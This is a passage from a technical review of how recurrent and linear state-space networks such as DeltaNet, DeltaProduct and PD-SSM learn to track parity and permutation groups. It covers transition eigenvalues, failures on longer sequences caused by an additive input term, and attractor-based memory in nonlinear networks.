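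Siems and colleagues trained models with 280 million parameters on 15,000 of these traces and tested them on traces of 128 commands with a print after every 16. Both the traces and the gaps between prints were twice as long as any in training. DeltaNet with the extended range tracked the state reliably with all five seeds. DeltaNet with the original range did not, and neither did a transformer trained from scratch on the same traces.

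The commands in these traces could be any of the 120 permutations in S5, yet five-layer DeltaNet failed on the standard S5 task with far more training sequences. A Python command that rearranges several variables takes many tokens, and DeltaNet can apply a new Householder factor at each one. This makes the code task more like the version with filler tokens than the standard version. The number of tokens per permutation probably explains only part of the difference in results, because the models in the code task were also much larger and had more layers.

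Training on code succeeded in all five runs, while training with filler tokens succeeded for two of three seeds. These results don't prove that training on code is more reliable, because if each run had a two-thirds chance of success, all five would still succeed about one time in eight.

Two conditions have the best evidence because researchers varied them while keeping the rest of the training fixed. The first is an extended eigenvalue range, which determined whether networks succeeded on parity, swaps in S5 and the code traces, and greatly improved Gated DeltaNet-2 on S3. The second is that the network can carry out each permutation with the factors and tokens available to it. Extra tokens, extra factors and a signed gate all helped networks meet this condition, in experiments on different groups and architectures.

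The evidence on curricula and labels is weaker because the experiments that used them also differed in many other ways. Still, short sequences and frequent labels are not sufficient. Two-layer AUSSM failed on S3 even with a curriculum that began at length 2 and a correct label at every step. DeltaNet learned the much larger S5 from partial labels up to eight commands apart.

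## Does the transition spectrum change suddenly?

It isn't known whether the eigenvalues jump when a linear RNN learns parity or permutations. Researchers have examined trained networks, in which one head seems to do most of the tracking. But no one seems to have published spectra for either task from successive checkpoints saved during training. A final spectrum doesn't show how quickly it formed, so a sudden rise in accuracy has several possible explanations.

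### What would count as a sudden change

Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, so a change is sudden only if it is fast compared with the rest of the run. One way to measure this is to count the steps a quantity takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total change. If accuracy takes 500 steps and an eigenvalue takes 50,000, only accuracy changed suddenly. If an eigenvalue moves quickly but long before the loss or accuracy responds, its movement doesn't explain their sudden change on its own.

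How sudden the change looks also depends on what one plots. In extended DeltaNet, the eigenvalue 1 - β equals -tanh(z/2), where z is the sigmoid's input. If z rises at a constant rate from -6 to 6, the eigenvalue makes the middle 80 per cent of its change in 36 per cent of the time, so its curve looks steeper than that of z. But near -1, an ordinary plot can hide an important change. A move from -0.9 to -0.99 is barely visible, yet it makes the memory about ten times as long. Plotting the eigenvalue's distance from -1 on a logarithmic scale would show this change.

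*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic et al., 2025) proves that an input's effect on a later output depends on the product of the eigenvalues of the transition matrices between them. The proof requires the matrices to share the same eigenvectors. In DeltaNet, they share them only if the keys are parallel or perpendicular. Otherwise, the eigenvalues of each token's matrix are not enough, and one has to multiply the matrices first and then compute the eigenvalues of the product.

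Those eigenvalues can change quickly even if β changes slowly. Suppose a token has two Householder factors with the same β and keys 60° apart. In the plane of the two keys, their product has trace 2 - 2β + β²/4 and determinant (1 - β)². Its eigenvalues are real until β reaches about 1.07, and then they become a complex pair of magnitude β - 1.

| β | Eigenvalue of each factor | Size of the product's eigenvalues | Angle of the product's eigenvalues |
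|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0 | 0° |
| 1.1 | -0.1 | 0.1 | 59° |
| 1.2 | -0.2 | 0.2 | 96° |
| 1.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 116° |
| 2.0 | -1 | 1 | 120° |

The angle covers four fifths of its range as β goes from 1.07 to 1.2. The number of complex eigenvalues jumps from zero to two at β = 1.07, but their magnitude is still so small that the state decays almost to zero within two steps. This jump is therefore weak evidence that the network has begun to track anything.

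The directions k can also change while every factor's eigenvalues stay fixed. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained networks in which each factor is always a full reflection, with eigenvalues -1 and 1. Versions without an additive input term still learned parity, S4, A5 and S5, with a median accuracy of 1.00 at 16 times the training length. For parity, each token applies a single reflection. A 0 must leave the state unchanged, so its reflection direction must be orthogonal to the state. The transitions for 0 and 1 have the same spectrum before and after training, and differ only in their directions.

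The squared cosine between two tokens' keys measures how closely their directions align. It doesn't depend on the sign of k, which has no effect on the factor, or on the coordinates inside a head, which are arbitrary. Even a large change in the direction of k has almost no effect while β is close to 0.

### Reading a trained network

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems and colleagues examined a one-layer network that had learned S4 with two Householder factors per token. They fed it all 24 permutations and recorded both β values in each of its 12 heads. Head 6 was the only one in which both values were near 2 for every permutation. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to that head's 32-dimensional keys. Three components explained over 95 per cent of the variance.

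This is what a network that tracks S4 by rotating a cube should look like, but the three-dimensional keys alone would not prove it. If the network used permutation matrices, its keys would also span only three dimensions, because the entries of each key, such as (1, -1, 0, 0)/√2, would add up to zero. But both β values are near 2 for every permutation, so each of the 24 transitions must be close to a product of two full reflections, which is a rotation with determinant 1. This rules out permutation matrices, because the matrix that swaps two objects is a single reflection with determinant -1.

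The angles between the paired keys would be a more direct test. Each rotation of the cube turns by twice the angle between its two mirrors, so six permutations should have keys 45° apart, eight 60° apart, and nine 90° apart. The identity should have parallel keys, so that its two reflections cancel. The angles would also let one compute the eigenvalues of each token's full transition, which cannot be determined from β alone.

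The expected spectrum also depends on the form of the output. Howe's networks needed three factors for S4, although two were enough in *DeltaProduct*. In Howe's task, the network has to output the position of one chosen object, using a linear readout of a state vector. In the cube representation, each object is a diagonal with two interchangeable ends. A linear readout can't treat opposite vectors as the same object, so Howe argues that this task forces the network to use permutation matrices, in which a cycle of four objects takes three reflections. Someone who expected the cube's eigenvalues in this task could wrongly conclude that a successful network had not learned the group.

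The DeltaNet that Siems and colleagues trained on Python traces is much larger, with 18 layers of 8 heads. On a trace of 512 commands, many of its β values were above 1, so negative eigenvalues were common. But β stayed consistently near 2 only in head 3 of layer 12, whose keys lay in a much lower-dimensional space than those of any other head.

A negative eigenvalue doesn't by itself show that a network tracks parity or permutations. The eigenvalue also has to vary between tokens in the right way. Khavari and colleagues showed that a fixed transition of -1 records only whether the position is odd or even. Networks also don't always use negative eigenvalues when their design permits them. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) describes a DeltaNet variant that could learn negative eigenvalues, but the trained model had none.

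### What happens when a head's β is reduced

Recorded values don't show whether the network's answers depend on a head. To test this, Siems and colleagues scaled down β in layer 12, one head at a time, until that head's eigenvalues lay between 0 and 1 instead of between -1 and 1. The test traces had five variables and 64 commands, with a print after every second command. Scaling head 3 reduced accuracy substantially, while scaling any of the other seven heads left it unchanged.

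This is strong evidence that the network relies on head 3. The paper concludes that this head alone enables state tracking, which goes slightly further than the test shows, because the test covered only one layer and left 136 heads in other layers untouched. None of those heads kept β near 2, so another head that tracks by reflection seems unlikely. But earlier layers must at least translate a Python command of many tokens into a series of reflections, so damaging them might break tracking too.

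The test also changes more than the eigenvalues, because β in DeltaNet multiplies the additive input term as well as the transition. A smaller β therefore weakens what the head writes into its state. The same scaling also affects some heads much more than others. Halving a β of 2 turns a reflection into a projection, which erases the state in that direction, while halving a β of 0.6 only makes the head forget more slowly. A cleaner test would reduce β only in the transition and choose the reduction for each head so that all the heads' eigenvalues change by the same amount.

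Running the same test on checkpoints could show when the network starts to rely on head 3. Before that point, scaling the head's β should not hurt performance. The first step at which scaling does hurt performance could then be compared with the step at which β approached 2. Siems and colleagues ran the test only on the trained network.

### Spectra recorded during training

The closest published measurements for linear RNNs come from other tasks. Rickenbach and colleagues show eigenvalue distributions at the start, halfway point and end of training, for image classification and for judging whether film reviews are positive. Their models include Mamba-2 and an older state-space model called S4, which is unrelated to the group S4. In the S4 model, most eigenvalues started with sizes between 0.5 and 1 and ended concentrated near 1. Mamba-2's final distribution also differed substantially from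 its initial one.

These snapshots show that the spectrum moves, but they are too far apart to show how fast. The image runs lasted 50 epochs, so a change that took one epoch would look the same as one that took 25. The histograms also pool many eigenvalues, so we can't follow a single one, and they show the magnitudes of complex eigenvalues but not their angles.

*Complex KDA* records eigenvalues in language models. The theories of Bordelon and colleagues and of Proca and colleagues give complete eigenvalue paths for networks with a fixed transition matrix.

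Two studies of nonlinear networks come closer to the measurement needed. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a three-unit network that learned to predict the next observation in an environment with three states. It records prediction accuracy and the number of complex eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix over 30 runs. A real 3 × 3 matrix has none or two, and the number switched back and forth during training, with an average above 1.5. This switching is another reason not to treat the first appearance of a complex pair as the moment of learning.

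In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), networks of 150 units learned to imitate a random process that moves between hidden states. A nonlinear network has no single transition matrix, so the study uses the Jacobian, the matrix that best approximates the update near a given state. The fractions of unstable and complex eigenvalues rose sharply around the epoch when the outputs began to switch between clusters at about the right rate. This happened for processes with two to five hidden states in a chain and for cyclic and fully connected processes.

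There is no plot like this for parity and permutations, with spectrum and behaviour on the same time axis. However, this plot only shows fractions of eigenvalues on one side of a boundary. If many eigenvalues lie just short of the boundary, a small shift can move them all across, and the fraction rises sharply even though no eigenvalue has moved far. Plotting the eigenvalues themselves would show whether this had happened.

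### Hidden progress in other networks that learn groups

Several studies cited by Marchetti and colleagues found that feedforward networks trained on modular addition often represent numbers as points on a circle and add them by rotation. Recording the strength of each rotation in the weights can also provide a progress measure, a quantity that shows a solution forming before accuracy improves.

Marchetti and colleagues' theory explains why such progress can be invisible in the loss. During a plateau, the direction of a unit's weights settles while their size is still close to zero. The unit therefore contributes almost nothing to the output, and the loss barely changes until the weights grow.

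Something similar could happen in DeltaNet if the keys settle into the right plane before β approaches 2, but β could also approach 2 first. The theory doesn't determine the order because it covers a feedforward network in which the same weights determine both direction and size, whereas DeltaNet computes k and β from separate weights.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that multiplies two group elements. It proves that, from a random start, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation. The representations compete within each neuron, and the process converges exponentially. The training equations are deterministic, so the initial weights determine which representation dominates. A small initial advantage can quickly grow into complete dominance, even though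 the weights change continuously.

### Three explanations for a jump in accuracy

Suppose a network's accuracy on parity goes from chance to perfect within a few hundred steps. The eigenvalue for an input of 1 may have jumped close to -1 during those steps. It may instead have drifted smoothly and crossed a threshold, as in the one-number calculation, where accuracy jumps as the eigenvalue passes zero. Or some head may have had a suitable transition from the start, as in the frozen network of Ebrahimi and Memisevic, and training only taught the rest of the network to use it.

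Measuring the eigenvalue of the head that ends up doing the tracking, at many checkpoints of a single run, would distinguish between these explanations. Another test is to freeze all transitions just before accuracy rises and continue training the other weights.

| Explanation | Eigenvalue of the tracking head on a 1 | Accuracy if the transitions are frozen just before the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Near its starting value, then most of the way to -1 while accuracy rises | Stays at chance |
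| Drift across a threshold | Moves steadily before, during and after the rise | Stays at chance if the threshold is still ahead |
| Selection of a suitable head | Already suitable at the start and changes little | Rises anyway |

For permutations, β and the key angles would take the place of the single eigenvalue, since a jump could occur in either.

Testing several lengths at once would provide further evidence. If the decoder fails once the signal falls below 1 per cent of its original size, the network can handle about 44 ones at an eigenvalue of -0.9, about 460 at -0.99 and about 4,600 at -0.999. Accuracy should therefore rise on short strings before long ones if the eigenvalue drifts towards -1, and at nearly the same time on all of them if it jumps almost all the way. However, curves that rise together would not rule out a drift, because a decoder that rescales its input and reads only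 the sign becomes correct at every length as soon as the eigenvalue turns negative.

Long-sequence accuracy can also mislead about when a network learns to track the group. In some of Howe's networks, the reflections already tracked the group correctly, but the additive input term caused errors on long sequences. Experiments should therefore record accuracy at both the training length and longer lengths, alongside the spectrum.

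Selection in its strict form is unlikely for DeltaNet with an ordinary random start. An eigenvalue below -0.98 requires z to be above 4.6, and if the initial values of z follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only about two in a million exceed that. It is more plausible that a weaker form occurs, in which a head starts with a slightly negative eigenvalue or well-placed keys, gains an advantage over the others, and its eigenvalue then drifts towards -1. In Howe's networks, every factor is a full reflection from the start, so only the directions can give a head or a coordinate such an advantage.

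Some findings fit this weaker form. Only one of the 12 heads in the S4 network learned to use both reflections, and Siems and colleagues note that more heads made their results more reliable. If each head independently had a 10 per cent chance of starting well, a 12-head network would have at least one that started well 72 per cent of the time. But extra heads also add parameters and may make training easier in other ways, so better reliability isn't proof of selection. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* adds some indirect support from state-space models on other tasks. The models' output weights changed considerably during training even when the eigenvalues were trainable, and the paper suggests that learning may happen mainly through parameters other than the eigenvalues.

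A direct test of selection would be to reset the tracking head's β and key weights to their initial values in the trained network. If the network still got short sequences right, the head was suitable from the beginning. If accuracy fell to chance, the result would be harder to interpret, because the other weights have adapted to the trained head and might not work with a slightly different one. Freezing the transitions before training would avoid this problem, since the other weights could adapt to the frozen transitions.

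Recording the spectrum itself would take very little storage. For the S4 network, both β values and both keys for all 24 permutations in all 12 heads come to about 19,000 numbers per checkpoint. Training took roughly 195,000 steps, so at four bytes per number, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps would produce about 74 megabytes per run. Each seed would need its own curves, because averaging over seeds can hide a jump.

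## Why do trained models fail on sequences longer than those they saw?

A linear RNN can be perfectly accurate at its training length and fall to chance accuracy on sequences a few times longer, even if its architecture can represent a solution for every length. In one family of small networks, most of these failures come from the additive input term b(x), a vector that each token adds to the state. Without it, the networks track permutations at 16 times the training length. But other architectures include the term and still extrapolate, and it isn't yet clear why.

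Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the failures of diagonal networks to solutions being hard to find by gradient descent, but that doesn't explain what goes wrong during training. Howe looked for a specific cause by deleting only one term from a network.

### Deleting the additive input term

Howe's network has a single layer with a state of 112 numbers. Each token applies a fixed number of full reflections to the state and then adds b(x) = W_b e, where W_b is a trained matrix and e is a trained vector that represents the token. A linear readout gives an answer after every token. The comparison network lacks b(x) but is otherwise identical. With enough reflections, it can still represent every task in the experiment, so removing b(x) affects only which solution training finds.

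Each task has two tokens that rearrange a set of objects, and the network must report the position of one chosen object as the objects move. The tokens are a swap and a cycle of four objects for S4, a cycle of three and a cycle of five for A5, and a swap and a cycle of five for S5. Howe trained on sequences of 32 tokens and tested on sequences of 512, with five seeds per setting. The table shows median accuracy at the 32nd and 512th tokens.

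| Task | Reflections per token | Guessing | With b(x), token 32 | With b(x), token 512 | Without b(x), token 32 | Without b(x), token 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modulo 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| S4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| S4 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
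| A5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| S5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among the networks that fit sequences of the training length, those with and without b(x) are equally accurate at that length. On longer sequences, the accuracy of networks with b(x) collapses within two to four times the training length, while networks without it remain accurate up to the longest sequences tested on every task except counting modulo 3.

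The growth of the state suggests why accuracy falls to chance. With two tokens and four reflections each, the transitions change at most eight directions of the state. The other 104 or more stay fixed, so whatever b(x) adds there accumulates in proportion to the number of tokens and is about 16 times as large at token 512 as at token 32. The part of the state that holds the answer keeps the same length, because reflections preserve length. If the readout responds even slightly to the growing part, it will eventually give the same answer for almost every sequence. This is an inference, since Howe reports that the state grows but not in which directions.

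### How many reflections a task needs

In the rows where networks fail even at token 32, the number of reflections is smaller than the largest reflection length among the tokens. The reflection length of a permutation matrix P is rank(I - P), or the number of dimensions in the state minus the number that P leaves fixed. A product of m reflections fixes every vector perpendicular to all m of their directions, so it cannot equal P if m is smaller than rank(I - P). A cycle of n objects fixes only one of its n dimensions, so its reflection length is n - 1, which is 1 for a swap, 3 for a cycle of four and 4 for a cycle of five.

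The number of reflections a permutation needs depends on how the network represents it. If the four objects are represented as the diagonals of a cube, a cycle of all four is a quarter-turn of the cube, which fixes one of three dimensions and so needs only two reflections. The DeltaProduct networks of Siems and colleagues could use this representation, but the form of the answer in Howe's task rules it out, because a linear readout cannot treat the two ends of a diagonal as one object.

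A similar argument applies to A5. In its three-dimensional representation, the state can be at any of 60 points, and the chosen object is in any given place at 12 of them. For every place, those 12 points average to the origin. A linear readout scores each place with a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant, so each score's average over any of the five sets of 12 points equals its constant. For the readout to be right at all 60 points, each place would need a larger constant than every other, which is impossible.

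The form of the answer doesn't change the number of factors required for S5, because a cycle of five needs four reflections in every representation that keeps all 120 permutations distinct. It can change the number for S4 and A5, so two experiments on either group can find different numbers and both be correct.

### Training away from an exact solution

The additive term might hurt only because a random initialization lies closer to a bad solution than to a good one. To test this, Howe built exact solutions for parity and S5 by hand with W_b set to zero, checked that accuracy was 1.00 at every tested position, and then trained the models from there as usual.

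Training moved networks that started at the exact solution away from it. The size of the additive term grew from 0 to 0.41 on parity and from 0 to 0.77 on S5. Accuracy at token 512 fell to 0.50 on parity and 0.23 on S5, which is at or near guessing. Networks that started at the same solution but had no additive term stayed at 1.00. Howe therefore calls the additive route an attractor in the space of weights during training, not in the network's state.

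Howe's explanation is that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises, even when the model's answer is already right. The additive term can raise the scores by lengthening the state, which reflections cannot do. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the readout could also raise the scores by increasing its weights.

The optimiser may contribute too. With Adam, a weight can move by about the learning rate at every update even when its gradient is tiny. Howe's settings give about 300 updates at a learning rate of 0.003, so a weight could move by almost 1. Plain gradient descent might leave the additive term much smaller.

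### The correct solution underneath

Before running the main experiments, Howe predicted in the project's repository that setting W_b to zero after training would ruin accuracy even at token 32 if the networks with b(x) had learned a shortcut that depended on it. The prediction failed, as all 49 trained networks that had fit the training length with b(x) still fit it without b(x).

Many of them also became accurate on long sequences without further training. The table covers the networks with the smallest sufficient number of reflections and counts a seed as successful if its accuracy at token 512 exceeds 0.9.

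| Task | Median accuracy at token 512 after zeroing W_b | Successful seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| S4 | 0.99 | 4 of 5 |
| A5 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |
| S5 | 0.99 | 5 of 5 |
| Modulo 3 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 |

In 18 of the 20 networks for the first four tasks, the reflections already tracked the group correctly, but the additive term hid this. A network that scores at chance on long sequences may therefore have the right transition matrices, and accuracy alone would not show it.

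The same test must be changed to work on standard layers. Mamba, for example, starts from a zero state, so without additive input its state would stay zero. One could keep the additive input for a special first token and set it to zero afterwards.

### Extra reflections and counting modulo 3

Zeroing W_b helps much less when the model has more reflections per token than it needs. On parity with two or four reflections per token, it restored long-sequence accuracy in only one or two of the five seeds. Howe suggests that the extra reflections adapt to the additive term during training, so they are wrong once the term is removed.

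Counting modulo 3 fails even in networks that never had the term. Some seeds reached 1.00 at token 512, but the median was 0.34 with two reflections and 0.00 with four. A score of zero is worse than guessing and points to a systematic error. Suppose one token turns the state by a third of a circle, the other leaves it unchanged, and the learned turn is half a degree too large. After 32 random tokens, about 16 of which turn the state, the error is only 8°, so the nearest of the three positions is still correct. After 512 tokens the error is about 128°, so the nearest position is the next one around the circle, and nearly every answer is wrong.

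The networks tracked A5 perfectly even though neither of its tokens is a swap (both are even permutations). This refutes Howe's earlier guess that a swap among the tokens keeps a solution exact. Howe leaves open why some solutions stay exact, but notes that counting modulo 3 involves a single rotation, while the successful permutation tasks involve operations that don't commute.

A rough calculation suggests that when every turn is in the same plane, the errors add up and grow 16-fold between tokens 32 and 512. In S4, A5 and S5, the surrounding permutations carry each error into a different direction. Small errors therefore partly cancel over a random sequence, and their total grows only with the square root of the length, or fourfold over the same range. Training on 32 tokens would therefore leave a more accurate solution for these groups than for counting modulo 3. Measuring the learned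 angles in both kinds of network would test this.

### Networks that keep the additive term

Howe's study covers one architecture, one optimiser and one short training schedule. Its parity results differ from those of Grazzi and colleagues, who found that DeltaNet with the extended eigenvalue range extrapolated from 40 tokens to 256 even though it has an additive term.

DeltaNet adds its input only along the key k, the direction in which the same token changes the state, so nothing can accumulate in directions that no token touches. With β = 2, the addition shifts the mirror sideways. If all the shifted mirrors still pass through a common point, the state moves around that point as it would have moved around the origin. The state can drift only if the mirrors have no common point. Howe's b(x) can point anywhere, so it may do more damage than DeltaNet's term. Confining b(x) to the reflected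 directions in Howe's network would test how much this difference matters.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. In *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models*, Terzić, Hersche and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer complex diagonal networks, with and without an additive term, on two tasks, each based on a group with 60 elements. One was a pair of counters, modulo 2 and modulo 30. The other was D30, the symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon, in which the order of operations matters. Training sequences had up to 90 tokens. The table gives the best seed's average accuracy (%) on lengths up to 600.

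| Network | Readout | Pair of counters | D30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, no additive term | Linear | 100 | 8.4 |
| Diagonal, no additive term | Nonlinear | 87.6 | 8.4 |
| Diagonal, with additive term | Linear | 65.8 | 11.3 |
| Diagonal, with additive term | Nonlinear | 81.7 | 61.0 |
| SD-SSM, with additive term | Linear | 100 | 100 |

All the diagonal networks fit the counters at the training lengths, so the additive term affected only their extrapolation. On D30, a diagonal network cannot do the task without the term, because diagonal matrices commute, so that comparison cannot show whether the term interferes with a solution the network could otherwise learn.

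SD-SSM builds each transition as a mixture of trained dense matrices, and it extrapolated perfectly on both groups with the additive term in place. When Terzić and colleagues replaced the linear map in its readout with a two-layer network, its best accuracy on arithmetic modulo 5 fell from 99.9 to 71.9 per cent. A more flexible readout may make it easier to fit patterns that hold only at the training lengths, though it helped the diagonal networks with an additive term.

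Ebrahimi and Memisevic also found that the effect of additive terms depends on the transition. They trained on sequences of 2 to 10 numbers and tested on sequences of 500, scaling the scores so that 0 means guessing. One network could only rotate the state in fixed planes. On addition modulo 2, 3, 5, 10 and 25, it scored at least 0.98 without additive terms and at most 0.01 with an additive term that depended on the token. In their full bilinear network, where the transition matrix can be any linear function of the token's embedding, additive terms made no difference on any task. The rotating network was unreliable even without additive terms. In a separate set of runs, it fit the training lengths perfectly for both modulo 3 and modulo 5, but at length 500 it scored 0.00 on modulo 3 and 1.00 on modulo 5. Slightly wrong rotation angles could also produce this pattern.

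*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) introduced PD-SSM, the clearest counterexample to a general rule against additive terms. Its transition matrix is a product PD. Each column of P contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so P moves whole entries of the state. D is diagonal, with complex entries of magnitude less than 1. One layer with a state of N numbers can represent any machine with N states.

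The researchers trained one-layer networks on up to 40 tokens and tested them on up to 256. They varied how many different permutations could appear as tokens and compared PD-SSM with a gated version of DeltaProduct that used four factors and the extended range. The table gives the best result from three seeds, in per cent.

| Group | Permutations used as tokens | Gated DeltaProduct | PD-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
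| A5 | 2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| A5 | 12 | 60.5 | 100 |
| S5 | 4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| S5 | 8 | 57.4 | 100 |
| S5 | 32 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

PD-SSM extrapolates perfectly on S5 with up to eight permutations, despite its additive term. With 32 permutations, it does little better than guessing. Its 128-number state is large enough for the 120 elements of S5, so this failure must come from training.

PD-SSM may avoid the problems in Howe's networks because P is exact. It can cycle entries without learning an angle, so no small rotation error builds up. If the trained network uses one entry per group element, as in the theoretical construction, every permutation except the identity also moves all of those entries. Additive contributions then spread across the state instead of collecting in one place. The shrinkage from D is a less likely explanation because, although it keeps the sum of the additive contributions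 bounded, it weakens the stored answer at the same rate. Terzić and colleagues didn't train a version without the additive term, so the term's effect in PD-SSM is unknown.

Newer scores support the idea that exact rotations are a separate difficulty. *FLASH PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) compares two-layer networks on parity and on movement around a ring of five positions, with a label only after the last token. The networks again train on sequences of up to 40 tokens and are tested on sequences of up to 256. The model called FLASH PD-SSM is a faster version of PD-SSM that picks one stored matrix per token instead of mixing several. The table gives the mean accuracy over five seeds, in per cent.

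| Model | Parity | Ring of five |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| DeltaNet, range [-1,1] | 97.7 | 46.7 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 98.0 | 46.3 |
| Mamba-3 | 76.5 | 69.0 |
| PD-SSM | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| FLASH PD-SSM | 99.0 | 92.7 |

All five models have an additive term, and four of them extrapolate well on parity. On the ring, which requires fifths of a turn, only the two that can move entries exactly do well. The scores don't show whether the other three learned slightly wrong angles or no rotation at all.

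Sometimes a network needs the additive term. Howe points out that when a sequence reveals parts of the current state, as the print statements in the Python traces do, the network has to write that information into its own state. In a language model, the term also carries the content of the text. Deleting the term is therefore a way to diagnose the problem in group tasks, but not a general remedy.

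### States that never occur in training

Another proposed explanation is that recurrent networks fail on long sequences because those sequences lead to states that the shorter training sequences never produce (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*). The rest of the network was not trained on such states, so it may not process them correctly.

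Their evidence comes from language models. In a Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. They then continued training briefly, changing only the starting state. In one method, which they call state passing, the model starts from the final state of another text. After 100 steps of this, Mamba-2 models of every size they tested could handle 32,000 tokens. Starting from random noise helped only the smallest model, and only slightly. Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states worked better, but not for the largest model.

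So the starting states have to resemble those that long texts produce. Keeping the state small doesn't seem to matter, because the state was larger at almost all positions after state passing.

Howe argues that unvisited states cannot explain the exact-start experiment. An exact solution for S5 has only a small, fixed set of states, and short sequences already reach them, yet training still moved the network away from that solution. This is a good argument about why the network leaves the solution, but once the additive term has grown, long sequences push the state into regions that training never covered, so both explanations can hold.

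If they do, state passing might prevent the damage in group tasks. Each training sequence would start from the final state of an earlier one, and its labels would continue from that sequence's running product. An additive term that makes the state drift would then cause errors during training, so gradient descent would tend to shrink it. Neither Howe nor Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this on group tasks.

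In the closest experiment, Terzić and colleagues trained networks on A5 with every sequence starting from a randomly chosen element of the group. The best SD-SSM reached 83 per cent accuracy on sequences of up to 500 tokens after training on sequences of five, and 100 per cent after training on sequences of eight. Random starting elements expose the network to the whole group even in very short sequences, which may be why such short training sequences were enough. However, Terzić and colleagues did not compare random starts with a fixed one, and the random starts were exact group elements, without the drift that builds up over a long sequence.

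Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also found that longer training can worsen extrapolation. One Mamba-2 model handled long texts until its training text exceeded 7.5 times the amount a standard rule recommends for its size. Accuracy on long sequences also fell during training in Howe's exact-start runs. A network that fails on long sequences at the end of training may therefore have handled them correctly at an earlier checkpoint.

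## How do nonlinear recurrent networks come to hold a discrete state?

A nonlinear recurrent network can hold a discrete value by keeping its state near an attractor, where the update corrects small errors. Attractors appear and vanish as training moves the weights past critical values, and the loss sometimes jumps when this happens. But a sudden drop in the loss and a new attractor can each occur without the other. In the most detailed study of parity, van Rossem and Saxe track how the network's states merge rather than look for attractors.

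### One neuron that remembers one bit

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) use "latching" to mean storing a bit so that irrelevant inputs can't erase it. They want a network to keep the bit for any length of time, to resist noise, and to learn to do both in reasonable time. Their main result is that the first two requirements conflict with the third.

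A single neuron can show how latching works. Without input, it updates its state by h → tanh(wh), where w is the weight of its connection to itself. With w = 1.5, the update leaves three values unchanged: 0, 0.859 and -0.859. At the two outer values the slope of the update is 0.39, so each step shrinks a small error to about 39 per cent of its size, and an error of 0.1 falls to about 0.00001 after ten steps. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so errors grow and the state moves away. The two outer values are therefore attractors. Every positive starting value leads to 0.859 and every negative one to -0.859, so the sign of the state stores one bit. The set of starting values that lead to an attractor is its basin.

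An input u changes the update to h → tanh(wh + u). For w = 1.5, a steady input below about -0.21 removes the positive attractor, and the state falls to the negative one. A weaker negative input cannot change the sign of a state that has settled at 0.859, however long it lasts. The sign can therefore store a bit that strong inputs can change but weak noise does not disturb. Bengio and colleagues use the fact that this threshold exists and grows in magnitude with w.

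They prove a similar bound for larger networks. Suppose that, within a distance d of the state's undisturbed path, the update multiplies the difference between any two states by at most λ < 1. Then inputs smaller than (1 - λ)d never push the state farther than d from that path. For the neuron with w = 1.5, this guarantees that inputs up to about 0.11, roughly half the true threshold, can't flip the state.

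Between 0 and about 0.44, the slope of this neuron's update is greater than 1, so a small disturbance grows at first and may carry the state across the boundary at 0. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a bit robustly latched only if the state is in the inner part of the right basin, where the update shrinks differences between nearby states.

### Why a robust memory is hard to train

The shrinking that protects the bit also weakens the signal used for training. To compute how an early state affected a late error, gradient descent multiplies the slopes of all the steps in between. If each slope is 0.39, the product after 20 steps is less than 10⁻⁸. Bengio and colleagues prove that while a network stays robustly latched, the gradient with respect to its earlier state must tend to zero.

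The table gives exact values for the single neuron. The fourth column is the strongest steady input the neuron can withstand without losing its bit.

| w | Attractors | Slope at the attractors | Input it withstands | Gradient left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

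The total gradient with respect to a weight doesn't vanish, because the weight also affects recent steps. But these recent effects are so much larger than the distant ones that the gradient no longer shows that a different weight would have moved the state to a better basin many steps earlier.

Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting deadlock with a two-part network. Part A has to detect an event at the start of the sequence, and part B has to store it until the end. Before B can latch, A's output hardly affects the final answer, so A gets no useful gradient. Once B latches reliably, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through B, so A still learns very slowly.

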